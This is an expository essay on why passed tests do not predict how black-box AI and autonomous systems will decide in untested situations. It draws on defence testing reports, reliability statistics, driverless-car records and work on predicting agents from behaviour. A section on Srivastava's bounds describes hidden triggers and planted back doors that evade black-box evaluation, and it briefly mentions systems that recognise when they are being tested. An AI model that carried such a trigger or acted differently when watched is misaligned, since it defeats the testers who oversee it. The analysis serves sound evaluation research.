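# Testing AI systems whose decision process is unknown, and recovering causal models of how they decide

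## What a tester has to know about a system that makes decisions

A decision system is any machine that uses information about its situation to select among alternatives. An anti-lock brake is one, since it reads the speed of a wheel and either releases the brake or leaves it on. Other examples are an autopilot, a chess program, a self-driving car and a language model that carries out tasks on a computer. The word "decision" here does not imply awareness. People who buy, license or operate such machines want to know in advance how they will behave, and the usual way to find out is to test them.

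A test shows what a system did in the situations the testers set up. To predict what it will do elsewhere, they also need to know which features of a situation it responds to, and how. For many modern systems nobody knows this, sometimes not even the developers. Analysts of American military testing described the problem this way between 2018 and 2020, but it isn't specific to weapons.

### How an ordinary test works

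*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a report from the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), describes four steps that testers follow for any system. They list the tasks that people will use the system for, choose outcomes to measure, work out which conditions are likely to affect those outcomes, and pick test points, which are the combinations of conditions under which they will run the system. A condition that they vary on purpose is called a test factor. For a cargo plane, one task might be climbing out of a mountain airfield, with rate of climb as the outcome and weight, altitude and air temperature as the factors. Each combination of weight, altitude and temperature that they test is a test point.

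A tester aims to learn where the system does well and where it does badly, which is more useful than a single pass or fail. Developers want to find the faults, officials want to know whether the system is worth the money, and operators want to know when to rely on it.

A system's operational space is the full range of situations that people expect it to meet in use, and testers can try only a few of them. For an aircraft, a few are enough because engineers can use aerodynamics to calculate roughly where the limits of safe flight lie. They fly test points near those limits and infer that flight is safe within them and fails beyond them. The results are still uncertain because instruments may be imprecise, tests may be flown imperfectly, and some conditions may go unrecorded. But testers don't doubt that weight and airspeed causally affect how the aircraft flies.

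The same aerodynamics applies from one aircraft to the next, but Porter and colleagues write that the physics of decision-making "can be totally different between systems". Two machines built for the same job may use different information to do it. Testers of human operators get by on common-sense assumptions about how people decide, but they have no good reason to apply those assumptions to a machine.

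### A porch lamp, and some vocabulary

Suppose a porch lamp comes on by itself every evening, and the new owner of the house wants to know what switches it on. It could be a light sensor or a timer inside the casing. As long as the casing stays shut, the lamp is a black box, meaning that a tester can see its inputs and outputs but does not know how it gets from one to the other. Whether a system is a black box therefore depends as much on what the tester knows as on the machine. According to Porter and colleagues, proprietary restrictions had already turned several otherwise transparent military systems into black boxes for the people testing them.

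Three variables are enough to describe the lamp: the hour *H*, the brightness on the porch *B*, and the state of the lamp *L*. The owner has two candidate descriptions.

- With a sensor: *B* depends on *H*, and *L* is "on" whenever *B* falls below a threshold.
- With a timer: *B* depends on *H*, and *L* is "on" whenever *H* lies between six in the evening and six in the morning.

Each description is a small structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on others, which we can use to compute the effects of interventions. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, whereas an observer only records the value it takes. To compute the effect, we replace that variable's equation with the chosen value and leave the other equations unchanged. For example, if the owner hangs a thick blanket around the lamp at noon, *B* becomes "dark" whatever the hour.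 The lamp should then come on according to the sensor description and stay off according to the timer description, so the owner can find out within a minute which prediction is correct.

Watching would have taken much longer. In late March it gets dark at about six, so both descriptions fit every evening. Hour and darkness are confounded, meaning that they occur together in the observations, so the owner cannot tell which one the lamp uses. By June the owner could tell, because a timer would light the lamp at seven in full sunshine and a sensor would not. The lamp's operational space included June, but the owner watched it only in March. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which people trained or tested a system and those in which they use it.

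A causal driver is a feature that, if changed while everything else is held fixed, changes the system's choice. If the lamp has a sensor, brightness is a causal driver. The hour predicts the lamp's state well in March, but it is not a causal driver, because the lamp doesn't change if the hour changes while brightness stays the same. A decision model is the tester's account of which causal drivers a system uses and how they combine into a choice. For the lamp, it consists of only the equation for *L*, since the equation for *B* describes the lamp's surroundings.

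A rough decision model can still be useful. An owner who knows that the lamp has a sensor, but not its exact threshold, can confidently predict whether the lamp will be on at noon or midnight and will make mistakes only around dusk.

### Three kinds of decision

Most systems that worry testers make several kinds of decision at once, and programme managers do not always recognise that they have such a system. Porter and colleagues write that when the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center asked acquisition programmes to report whether they involved AI, none replied, though the Center itself had counted several hundred that did. Budgets or politics may have contributed to the lack of replies, but the episode helps explain why the IDA team asked what a system decides instead of arguing over what counts as "real" AI.

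Their scheme is based on a theory of problem solving that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon published in 1972. In that theory, a task consists of possible states and procedures that lead from one state to another. The problem solver has a goal, represents the current state, and selects a procedure that leads towards the goal. A machine can take over any of these jobs.

Executive autonomy is the IDA team's term for setting goals. This includes sub-goals, such as "turn left at the next street", and limits on how to reach them, such as "avoid hitting pedestrians". Perceptual autonomy is judging the current situation. For example, a machine might reduce the angle of a person's gaze and the width of their pupils to a yes or no on whether the person is looking at it. Everything it does afterwards may depend on that one inference. Procedural autonomy is choosing the next action, as an autopilot does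 when it works the controls to hold a given speed and height.

The labels apply to individual tasks rather than whole machines. A robot sent to clear a minefield has to pick a path, tell mines from other objects, and disarm the mines. Its commanders might let the robot pick the path and identify the mines but decide for themselves whether to remove each one, perhaps because the robot cannot assess the risk to bystanders.

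What a tester should measure depends on whether the system is choosing actions, judging its situation or setting goals. Success at the goal is usually a fair measure of how well a system chooses actions, so established metrics will do, such as the probability that a missile hits its target. These metrics are less adequate for the other two kinds of decision. A system can misjudge its situation and then choose an action that would have been right if its judgment had been correct, and testers cannot tell this from a count of failures. If a system sets itself sub-goals, testing can be easier because testers can examine it in smaller pieces, while a system that makes only moment-to-moment choices needs testing from end to end. Porter and colleagues give OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game *Dota 2*, as a likely example of the latter. They also warn against ranking the three kinds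 by danger, since a weapon that sets no goals can still mistake a bus for a tank.

### The landmine and the sentry

By this definition, a landmine is a decision system. A pressure mine determines, without an operator, whether something heavy enough is standing on it. It doesn't require new test methods because its rule is well known. People can infer from the rule alone that the mine cannot tell a valid target from an invalid one, and armies can write instructions for its use accordingly.

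Porter and colleagues compare it with a sentry robot that shoots enemies who come too close, a task that is not fundamentally different. The tester has to know what criteria the robot uses to identify an enemy and how it detects that someone is near. If, in trials, the robot fired at every soldier and spared every civilian, but all the soldiers carried rifles and wore green, the trials would not show whether it responds to the rifle or to the colour. If it responds to the colour, it might shoot a farmer in a green coat.

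They make the same point by comparing a pressure mine with a mine that fuses data from several kinds of sensor. Both make the same decision, and testers should judge both by whether they pick out valid targets. But testers have to measure this in a different range of conditions for each mine. Testers who know a mine's decision rule need far fewer trials.

A machine can follow a known rule and still behave badly. The pressure mine is completely predictable, but it is also indiscriminate. The IDA team claims that predictability is still valuable, because commanders can plan around bad behaviour they can foresee, whereas a success that nobody could have predicted damages confidence in the testers' generalisations as much as a failure does. That seems right about inference, but predictability helps little where the bad behaviour is lethal and commanders cannot plan around it.

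### From the IDA papers to the 2025 guidebooks

The argument goes back to *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), an IDA paper for the Pentagon office that oversees testing during development. They held that testers could never establish how dependable a complex decision system is from mission results and black-box testing alone, because there are too many possible combinations of inputs, memory, missions and actions to try, and these are too poorly understood to sample. They exempted simple devices such as anti-lock brakes, for which ordinary testing is enough because the device compares one easily understood sensor reading with a threshold.

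Sparrow and colleagues were chiefly concerned with diagnosis. That year a Tesla on Autopilot had run into a stationary fire engine at 60 miles an hour, in one of two such crashes that they cite, and an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian at night. Investigators had not yet established why. A car may hit something because a sensor failed, because the software did not register the obstacle, because it registered the obstacle but reasoned badly about it, or because it selected a poor response. Each fault needs a different repair, but the wreck looks the same, so they wanted instruments inside the decision process. They distinguished this from "white-box" software testing, in which testers use their view of the code to cover it more exhaustively. They thought exhaustive coverage was out of reach, so testers would need to use the inside view to judge the system without it. They also conceded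 that some AI methods do not divide cleanly into perceiving, reasoning and selecting. This limitation matters more for a single large neural network than for software built in separate modules, and it applies equally to the three kinds of decision in the later report.

The 2020 report still called for an inside view of the system and made prediction central. The first of its six challenges is that standard test designs assume the test factors are causal, which testers cannot guarantee for a black box. Porter and colleagues respond with a sequence of steps. Testers obtain a candidate decision model from the system's design, from data on its behaviour, or from both. They screen it by asking whether a machine that decided this way could do the job at all. They verify it by comparing its predictions with the system's behaviour in systematic tests, and validate it by checking that the predictions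 also hold in realistic conditions of use. The final step is accreditation, the formal judgement that the model is good enough for a stated purpose.

Official guidance has since covered the problem, but it includes only part of this answer. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists black-box components among the main difficulties of testing because they cause "unknown performance in untested scenarios". It gives the example of a vehicle whose vision software might trigger a stop whenever it detects a certain shade of red, whatever the shape of the object. According to the guidebook, the patterns a learned component uses depend on its training data as well as its design and code, so inspecting the algorithm directly may be impossible.

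The guidebook is advisory ("not a directive") and recommends ten methods for dealing with black boxes. Several amount to more or harder testing: continuous testing through development, tests that mix live and simulated elements, separate measurement of the AI component, attacks by adversaries, automated searches for outliers and for the boundaries where behaviour changes, and further tests after delivery. The guidebook also recommends that programmes build systems with open architectures and write assurance cases, which are structured arguments from evidence to a claim such as "this vehicle is safe on this range". Runtime assurance adds a monitor that can override the system and bring it to a safe state, which limits the damage from a wrong prediction but does not improve the prediction.

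The remaining method, cognitive instrumentation, comes closest to what the IDA papers call for. Developers build in tools that record sensor readings, the system's internal representation of its surroundings and the path to each decision. Testers then manipulate the environment and watch how the system responds. The Department of Defense admits that this may not make AI components understandable and that resources for doing it are lacking. The ten methods also do not include recovering and accrediting a decision model as a separate task. A log of internal states is good evidence for such a model, but someone still has to work out which recorded quantities drive the choice. The guidebook's reference list includes neither IDA paper.

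There is more continuity in a companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which has a section on visibility into machine-learning models. David Sparrow, who led the 2018 paper, helped to present the guidebook in a public webinar that had "model visibility" on its programme (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025, *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*). In the companion volume, the Department of Defense treats AI that people wrote as explicit rules as "just software", with no special problem for testers. The volume on autonomous systems, however, contains a warning that large, complex software can be nearly impossible to analyse thoroughly even when it involves no learning. The warning fits the definition of a black box better, because the definition depends on what the tester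 can work out, and a million readable rules may be as hard to work out as a neural network.

Some testing requirements are binding. Defense Department regulations require programmes to use statistical methods of test design, and the department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests, which try a system under realistic conditions of use. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data, and their evaluation must cover how well humans can interpret the system's decisions. As issued in December 2024, the manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind most game-playing programs.

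## Why passed tests do not settle untested scenarios

The case that Porter and colleagues make against relying on black-box tests has four premises:

1. Testers cannot try every situation in a system's operational space.
2. They therefore have to generalise from the situations they tried to the rest.
3. To generalise, they need a model of what drives the system's behaviour.
4. A black box does not supply one.

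Testers cannot try every situation. Twenty features that are each either present or absent make more than a million combinations, and a city street has far more than twenty features. The claim that generalising from tested situations needs a model is more open to dispute. Porter and colleagues defend it by pointing out that anyone who predicts the result of a test they have not run assumes they know how the change in conditions will change the outcome, even if they never write that assumption down. The less testers understand a system, the more closely an untested situation must resemble a tested one for them to predict the result safely.

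Testers of a black box start without a model of how it decides. They can try to obtain one, but there are formal limits on what anyone can infer about a system's reasons from its choices.

### The road edge and the cliff

In many places the ground rises at the edge of the road, because there is a kerb, a pavement or a bank of earth. Porter and colleagues imagine a self-driving car trained and tested only in such places. The car may learn to detect the rise, and in every test it would appear to detect the edge of the road. On a mountain road with a drop at the side there is no rise to detect, so the car drives off the cliff.

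The rise and the road's edge are confounded in these tests, so one trial beside a ditch would help the testers find out which one the car detects, while another thousand streets with kerbs would not.

The car treats the cliff exactly as it treated every other stretch of road, so Porter and colleagues reject the idea that its behaviour suddenly changed when it crashed. Only the accuracy of the testers' prediction changed. When a system surprises testers, Porter and colleagues want them to ask whether it used the right information badly or used different information.

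### How much a clean record can show

Testers could count failures instead of trying to explain the system. Suppose each test is independent and has the same probability *p* of failure. The chance of passing all *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which the system would have a 5% chance of passing every test. Setting e^(−*np*) equal to 0.05 gives *p* = ln 20 / *n*, or about 3/*n*. If the system passes all of 300 tests, testers can be 95% confident that it fails no more than about 1% of the time.

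The same rule applies to hours of operation. Testers need about 3 billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years, without a failure to support a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Ten thousand copies running day and night would take 34 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, report that the most frequently quoted safety requirement for civil airliners is a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The limit formally excludes software faults, an exemption they consider unreasonable. The requirement is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a critical system that only just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

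Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did similar arithmetic at NASA for a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy, they would wait more than a million years on average for the first failure. With ten thousand copies, they would wait 114 years. Faster testing can shorten the wait for a system that receives one input a month. If testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the wait with one copy falls to 16 days. But a flight computer already handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time.

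Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem either, because the frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, total test time was 22 times the achieved average time between failures after 40 failures and repairs, and 70 times after 130. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

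Littlewood and Strigini also use Bayesian reasoning to ask how sure an observer should be after a clean record. An observer who starts with no opinion and sees *t*₀ hours without failure should put the chance of the system running another *t* hours without failure at *t*₀ / (*t* + *t*₀). A thousand clean hours therefore give an even chance of a thousand more, and a 95% chance of only about 53 more. To conclude after a thousand hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours, testers essentially have to believe it before they begin. That belief needs some other support, and knowledge of how the system works is an obvious candidate.

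Engineers still face these limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing but also warns that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) states that AI components alone cannot at present guarantee failure rates of around one in a hundred million hours. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting that rate would take 300 million hours of testing without a failure.

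### When use differs from testing

The 3/*n* rule applies only if the tests resemble use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how wrong a tester can be when the tests do not resemble use. In its setup, two systems behave identically except on inputs that contain a trigger, where one of them does harm. The tester draws *m* inputs at random, each with a probability ε of containing the trigger. In use, inputs contain it with a larger probability δ. If the harmful system's average loss on trigger inputs is higher than the safe system's by *L*, on a scale from 0 to 1, its risk in use is higher by δ*L*.

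With probability (1 − ε)^*m* the tester never meets the trigger. Both systems then give the same results, so the tester has to make the same estimate of risk for both. If the estimate lies between the two true values, its two errors add up to δ*L* and average δ*L*/2. Srivastava's derivation is looser by a factor of two. It shows that, for at least one of the two systems, the expected error is no smaller than

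(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*.

One of Srivastava's examples is a car that encounters very little snow in testing and then goes to a driver in a snowy region. Suppose snow appears in one test in 100,000 (ε = 0.00001) but on a fifth of trips in use (δ = 0.2), and the car always fails in snow and never otherwise (*L* = 1). There is about a 90% chance that 10,000 tests include no snow, so a car that fails on one trip in five could easily pass them all. The bound is 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045. To have a 95% chance of encountering snow, the tester would need ln 20 / ε tests, or about 300,000.

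A sensible tester would take the car somewhere cold rather than wait for snow. Srivastava's bound for adaptive testers, who choose each input based on earlier results, is far weaker, at (ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε), or about 0.000002 with the same numbers. The proof scatters the trigger at random across all possible inputs, so no choice of input is better than any other. But such a trigger is, on average, no more common in use than in testing, and the risk is small.

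Srivastava has to assume something like a cryptographic lock to hide a large risk from adaptive testers. Whoever supplies the inputs during deployment holds a secret key, and a tester without it cannot construct the trigger in any reasonable time. A deliberately planted back door could work this way, but an ordinary condition such as snow does not. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds concern worst cases and do not imply that typical trained models have such triggers. Systems that recognise when they are being tested raise a separate problem.

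The mathematics therefore supports the four premises less than the title of Srivastava's paper suggests. It shows that random testing can miss a condition that is rare in the tests but common in use. Testers can avoid this if they think of the condition, but that requires at least a hunch about what affects the system.

Srivastava also gives a positive result for white-box testers, who use a probe to detect from the system's internals whether the trigger is active. However, the definition of a white-box tester also includes access to samples from real use, which the other testers do not get. A black-box tester with the same samples and a way to score the outputs could estimate the risk by averaging the losses. By the standard inequality used in Srivastava's proof, about 740 samples are enough to estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Srivastava's white-box formula requires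 about 39,000, even with a perfect probe. The theorem is good evidence for collecting data from real use, but it does not isolate any benefit from examining the system's internals.

### Sampling from real use

If data from use are so valuable, testers may not need a model. They could draw situations at random from the system's actual work, count the failures and apply the 3/*n* rule. Pollsters estimate election results in much the same way, without a theory of how each voter decides.

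This objection is correct, and testers can learn something from a black box. But they learn an average, which may be a poor guide to the situations that matter to a particular user. Suppose a delivery robot completes 300,000 randomly chosen trips without a failure. The upper bound on its average failure rate, at 95% confidence, is then one in 100,000. If 1% of those trips were in snow, the robot has made only 3,000 snowy trips, and the bound for snow is one in 1,000. The record gives no bound for a condition that never came up.

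The average also applies only to one pattern of use. Littlewood and Strigini report that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" of an environment so that results from one site could predict reliability at another. Some industrial teams did make predictions that held up, but they knew what the later use would be and had selected test cases that represented it.

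The record of Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, illustrates both the strengths and the limits of sampling. Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to a company analysis that Fortune (November 2026) reported in "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...". Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, gives the difference as 841 crashes. Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers over the same distance. With 185 events, chance would typically change the count by no more than about 15% in either direction. If the human benchmark is fair, we can conclude that Waymo's cars injured people less often without understanding their software.

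An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo robotaxis crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06, over roughly 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). The title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that the average may not hold everywhere.

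On 11 November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets.

The closure is consistent with the crash figures. Nobody was hurt, so it adds nothing to the count of injury crashes, and the cars may well remain safer than human drivers on average. But the state had to decide about freeways, and for that it needed to know what the cars would do at the next closure. That depends on what they responded to at this one, which might have been the cones, the signs, a map that still showed the road as open, or the movement of other traffic. Nobody can tell which from an average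 over 270 million miles.

Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, object more generally to measuring incidents per mile because many miles do not test anything. In their example, a car joins a main road while another car approaches the same point at the same speed. If the danger zone extends five metres either side of that point, the cars can collide only if their distances from it differ by ten metres or less. If the difference is greater, even a car that completely ignores other traffic will merge safely. Li and colleagues prefer to count conflicts and their outcomes.

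A clean record may reflect luck, which is a good reason to doubt that it demonstrates skill. This is less of a problem for comparisons with human drivers, like Waymo's, because humans driving on the same roads benefit from the same luck.

### Licensing people

Driving examiners pass people after a short test without knowing how a candidate's brain works, so it may seem unfair to demand a model of how machines decide.

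Examiners do have a model, which consists of the common-sense assumptions that testers make about human operators. They assume that a candidate who stays clear of the kerb understands what a road is and does not want to fall off it, so they see no need to add a cliff to the test. Candidates also resemble the millions of people who have already passed. These assumptions can be wrong about an individual driver, but they have a long track record. The car that detects only rises in the ground would pass the same test, but the examiner's assumptions about it would be false.

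A manufacturer's record of successful earlier versions gives only limited assurance about the next one. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after *n* successes in *n* attempts, and with no prior opinion, the expected probability that the next product will also succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successful versions, the eleventh therefore has a one-in-twelve chance of failing. This calculation assumes that the new version is the same kind of product as the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between programs.

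The comparison with people is fairer where the required standard is modest. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, about 800,000 miles without an injury crash would show, with 95% confidence, that a machine did no worse on the same roads. A company with a small fleet can drive that far, so testers can show by counting crashes that a machine matches the average safety of human drivers, which they cannot do for the standard set for airliners.

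Porter and colleagues propose licensing AI systems in stages instead of after a single test. They borrow the procedure from the training of hospital doctors and intend it for systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate credibly. Developers would train the system in every skill, but officials would at first approve only the least risky one, for use under supervision. While using that skill, the system would also record what it would have done with the skills not yet approved. Officials would extend its permissions and relax supervision as the evidence accumulated. This produces evidence from realistic situations before anyone bears the full risk, but only about the situations that happen to arise.

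Sifakis also treats a licence as a sign that someone has evaluated an agent against established standards, but argues that good behaviour alone does not make an agent trustworthy. Assessors should also examine how the agent uses its knowledge to reach decisions. Someone must be accountable for what it does, and a car, unlike a licensed driver, cannot be prosecuted.

### Nearby cases

A car that stops for a pedestrian at 20 metres will probably stop for one at 21 metres. Testers assume this kind of gradual change whenever they test at two speeds and treat the speeds in between as safe. If similar situations produced similar behaviour, a reasonably dense set of tests would cover the whole operational space.

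Littlewood and Strigini explain that a bridge fails when the load on it is too great, so engineers can test it with a heavier load than it will ever carry. Programs tend to fail on particular combinations of events that nobody would recognise as extreme, so passing a severe test does not guarantee that a program will work in untested cases.

Li and colleagues looked for this problem in eight openly available autopilots. Four were modular, with separate components for separate jobs, and four were end-to-end AI systems. In most of the tests, the autopilot had to merge, change lanes or cross a junction while one vehicle approached and another stood in the road ahead. Li and colleagues counted one case as easier than another if every safe way of driving through the harder case was also safe in the easier one. Moving the other two vehicles further away, for example, makes a case easier. They call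 an autopilot rational if, whenever it passes a case, it also passes all the easier ones.

Each of the four AI autopilots passed a harder case but failed an easier one in at least one type of manoeuvre. This happened in 1.7% to 7.3% of test cases, depending on the system and the manoeuvre. Among the modular autopilots, only Apollo did so, in 3.9% of lane-change cases. In a separate trial, an AI autopilot called LMDrive merged ahead of a car that was 35 metres from the junction. When the testers added a second car ten metres behind the first, LMDrive waited for both to pass, although the second car should have made no difference.

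The autopilots also braked inconsistently. Li and colleagues had them brake from 30 metres per second and measured how much farther they travelled before stopping once they had slowed to 27.5. When the same manoeuvre started at 27.5, Apollo needed 26 metres more to stop and Autoware needed 22 metres more. Seven of the eight autopilots failed this kind of consistency check, so a successful stop from a high speed did not guarantee a successful stop from a lower one.

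In most of the cases that Li and colleagues tried, an autopilot that had passed a harder case also passed the easier ones. Similarity to a passed test is therefore a reasonable guide for a first guess, but a poor basis for safety claims when the acceptable failure rate is far below 1%.

Testers also cannot tell how similar two situations are for a system until they know which features it responds to. A person would consider a road with a kerb similar to a road with a drop, since both have an edge to stay away from, but for a car that detects only rises, the road with a drop is more like an open car park. Inferring that a system will handle an untested case because it passed similar ones therefore already assumes part of a model of how it decides.

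### Which inferences need a model

Generalising from tests does not always require a model of how the system decides. Without one, testers can still bound the system's average failure rate, provided that they sample from its real use, can recognise failures, and do not change the system afterwards. They can also compare that rate with the human average. They can find faults too, since a car that drives off a cliff has failed whatever the reason.

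Passed tests cannot show what the system will do in a situation they did not include, or in a class of situations they barely sampled. They also cannot show whether a result will hold in another city or for a new version of the software. Each of these predictions depends on an assumption about what the system responds to, and passing more tests on the same streets does not supply that assumption.

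The assumption can be much weaker than a full decision model. If testers had good reason to believe that an autopilot was rational in Li and colleagues' sense, they could test it near the limit of what is physically possible and, if it passed, infer that it would pass all easier cases, as they do with aircraft. Li and colleagues therefore recommend that developers design autopilots to have this property.

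Even with a good model of a system, claims of one-in-a-billion failure rates are hard to support. Butler and Finelli examined a popular scheme where three teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. This calculation uses knowledge of the system's structure, but it depends on the assumption of independence. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli concluded that confirming independence to the required standard would take as long as testing the whole system as a black box.

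## What observed choices can and cannot reveal about how a system decides

People infer what others believe and want by watching what they do. Someone who takes an umbrella on every cloudy morning probably expects rain and dislikes getting wet, and we can use that guess to predict what they will pack for a trip. A tester who has no model of how a machine decides could infer its reasons from its record of choices in the same way.

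Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) proved in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that even a perfectly competent system may be unpredictable in a new environment, however long a tester has watched it. In two other papers, Richens and Everitt helped prove that a system's choices can reveal a detailed model of its environment. The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what the tester can observe.

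### Assumptions that favour the tester

A world model is a system's own representation, explicit or implied, of how its environment works. Bellot and colleagues write it as a structural causal model, like the equations for the porch lamp. They require only that the system choose as if it used such equations, not that it contain them. A "belief" is any probability that follows from the world model, such as an 80% chance that a patient recovers after a certain treatment.

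They make three main assumptions:

- The system always picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to its world model. Utility is the quantity it tries to increase, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The system is "grounded", which means that its world model gives the true probabilities of what follows each possible decision in the training environment.
- The tester sees the circumstances, the decisions and the resulting utility, with unlimited data on every available decision.

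Prediction is then easy in the training environment. The tester works out which decision gives the best average result, and the system takes that one. Prediction becomes difficult when someone changes the environment and tells the system about the change.

### Two models that fit the same patients

In the main example, a medical system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. A patient either recovers (*Y* = 1) or doesn't (*Y* = 0), and the system tries to maximise recoveries. Blood pressure, *Z*, is also either 0 or 1. Everything else that matters about a patient, such as fitness, goes into a hidden variable with five equally likely cases. *Z* is naturally 1 in cases 1 and 4 and 0 in the others.

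Here are two possible world models, A and B. The table lists the cases in which each treatment works.

| | Works when *Z* = 1 | Works when *Z* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, treatment 0 | case 4 | cases 1, 3, 4 |
| Model A, treatment 1 | cases 1, 3, 4, 5 | cases 2, 4 |
| Model B, treatment 0 | cases 2, 3, 4, 5 | cases 3, 4 |
| Model B, treatment 1 | cases 1, 4 | cases 1, 2 |

We find what a tester would observe by giving each case its natural value of *Z* and looking up the result. In case 2, for example, *Z* is 0, and under both models treatment 0 fails and treatment 1 works.

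| Case | Natural *Z* | A: *Y* after treatment 0 | A: *Y* after treatment 1 | B: *Y* after treatment 0 | B: *Y* after treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The columns for A and B are identical. Both models predict that treatment 1 cures three patients in five and treatment 0 cures two in five. A system with either model therefore chooses treatment 1, and no amount of data from this environment can distinguish the models.

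Suppose the hospital now gives every patient a second drug that fixes *Z* at 1, so only the "*Z* = 1" column of the first table matters. Under model A, treatment 1 works in 4/5 of cases and treatment 0 in 1/5, so the system keeps choosing treatment 1. Under model B, treatment 1 works in 2/5 and treatment 0 in 4/5, so it switches to treatment 0. The models differ on cases 2, 3 and 5, where *Z* was never 1 before the drug.

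The training data also do not show which treatment is better for patients on the second drug. Even if a tester learned this from a clinical trial, they would still not know what the system will do, because its training did not determine that either.

### Ruling a decision out

If one of the available decisions is dangerous, a tester may only need to show that the system won't take it, without predicting exactly which decision it will take. Bellot and colleagues therefore ask whether some alternative has a higher expected utility than the dangerous decision in every world model that fits the observations. They call a system weakly predictable if the tester can rule out at least one decision this way, and strongly predictable if the tester can rule out all but one.

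The preference gap between two decisions is the difference in their expected utility in the new environment, according to the system's world model. It lies between −1 and 1. The tester doesn't know the gap but can find bounds on it.

In the medical example, cases 1 and 4 make up 40% of patients. Their *Z* was already 1, so the second drug doesn't change their results. Treatment 1 cures both cases (40% of all patients) and treatment 0 cures one (20%). Either treatment could cure any share of the remaining 60%, from none to all. The system may therefore expect treatment 1 to cure anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 anywhere from 20% to 80%.

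The smallest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. The smallest possible gap in favour of treatment 0 is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8. Neither number is above zero, so the tester cannot rule out either treatment. The tester still learns from the observations that the system cannot prefer treatment 0 by more than 0.4. Model B reaches that limit, while model A has a gap of 0.6 in favour of treatment 1.

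The same reasoning gives a simple rule when the treatment does not affect *Z* and the system knows nothing else about the patient. Let *p* be the share of training cases in which *Z* already had the new value, and let *s*₁ and *s*₀ be the recovery rates in those cases under treatments 1 and 0. The tester can rule out treatment 0 if *ps*₁ is greater than *ps*₀ + (1 − *p*), or in other words if

*s*₁ − *s*₀ > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

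With *p* = 0.4, the difference in recovery rates would have to exceed 1.5, which is impossible. No result can rule out a treatment unless the new value occurred in more than half of the training cases. If it occurred in 80% of them, a difference of more than 25 percentage points would be enough. For the car that drives off a cliff, *p* is zero because its training cases included no road edge without a rise.

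### More environments and vaguer changes

Experience in more environments narrows the limits. Suppose a hospital is about to fix both blood pressure and diet, and only 20% of its ordinary patients already have both new values. Records of ordinary patients alone could not rule out any treatment. But suppose the system has also worked in a ward that fixes diet at the new value, where 60% of patients have the new blood pressure. Those patients' results carry over, so if their recovery rates under two treatments differ by more than about 67 percentage points, the worse treatment can be ruled out.

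Vague information has the opposite effect. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the system learns that the process behind some variable has changed, but not how, the tester can never rule out any decision. The preference gap can then be as low as −1 for every pair of decisions, whatever the system did in training.

In an intermediate case, nobody knows how the process has changed, but everyone knows how common each kind of patient now is. In the example, the hospital moves the system to an older population in which 90% of patients have *Z* = 1, up from 40%. For patients with *Z* = 1, the limits are −0.55 and −1, so the tester still cannot exclude either treatment. The formula for this case is conservative and may fail to exclude some decisions that a tester could rule out.

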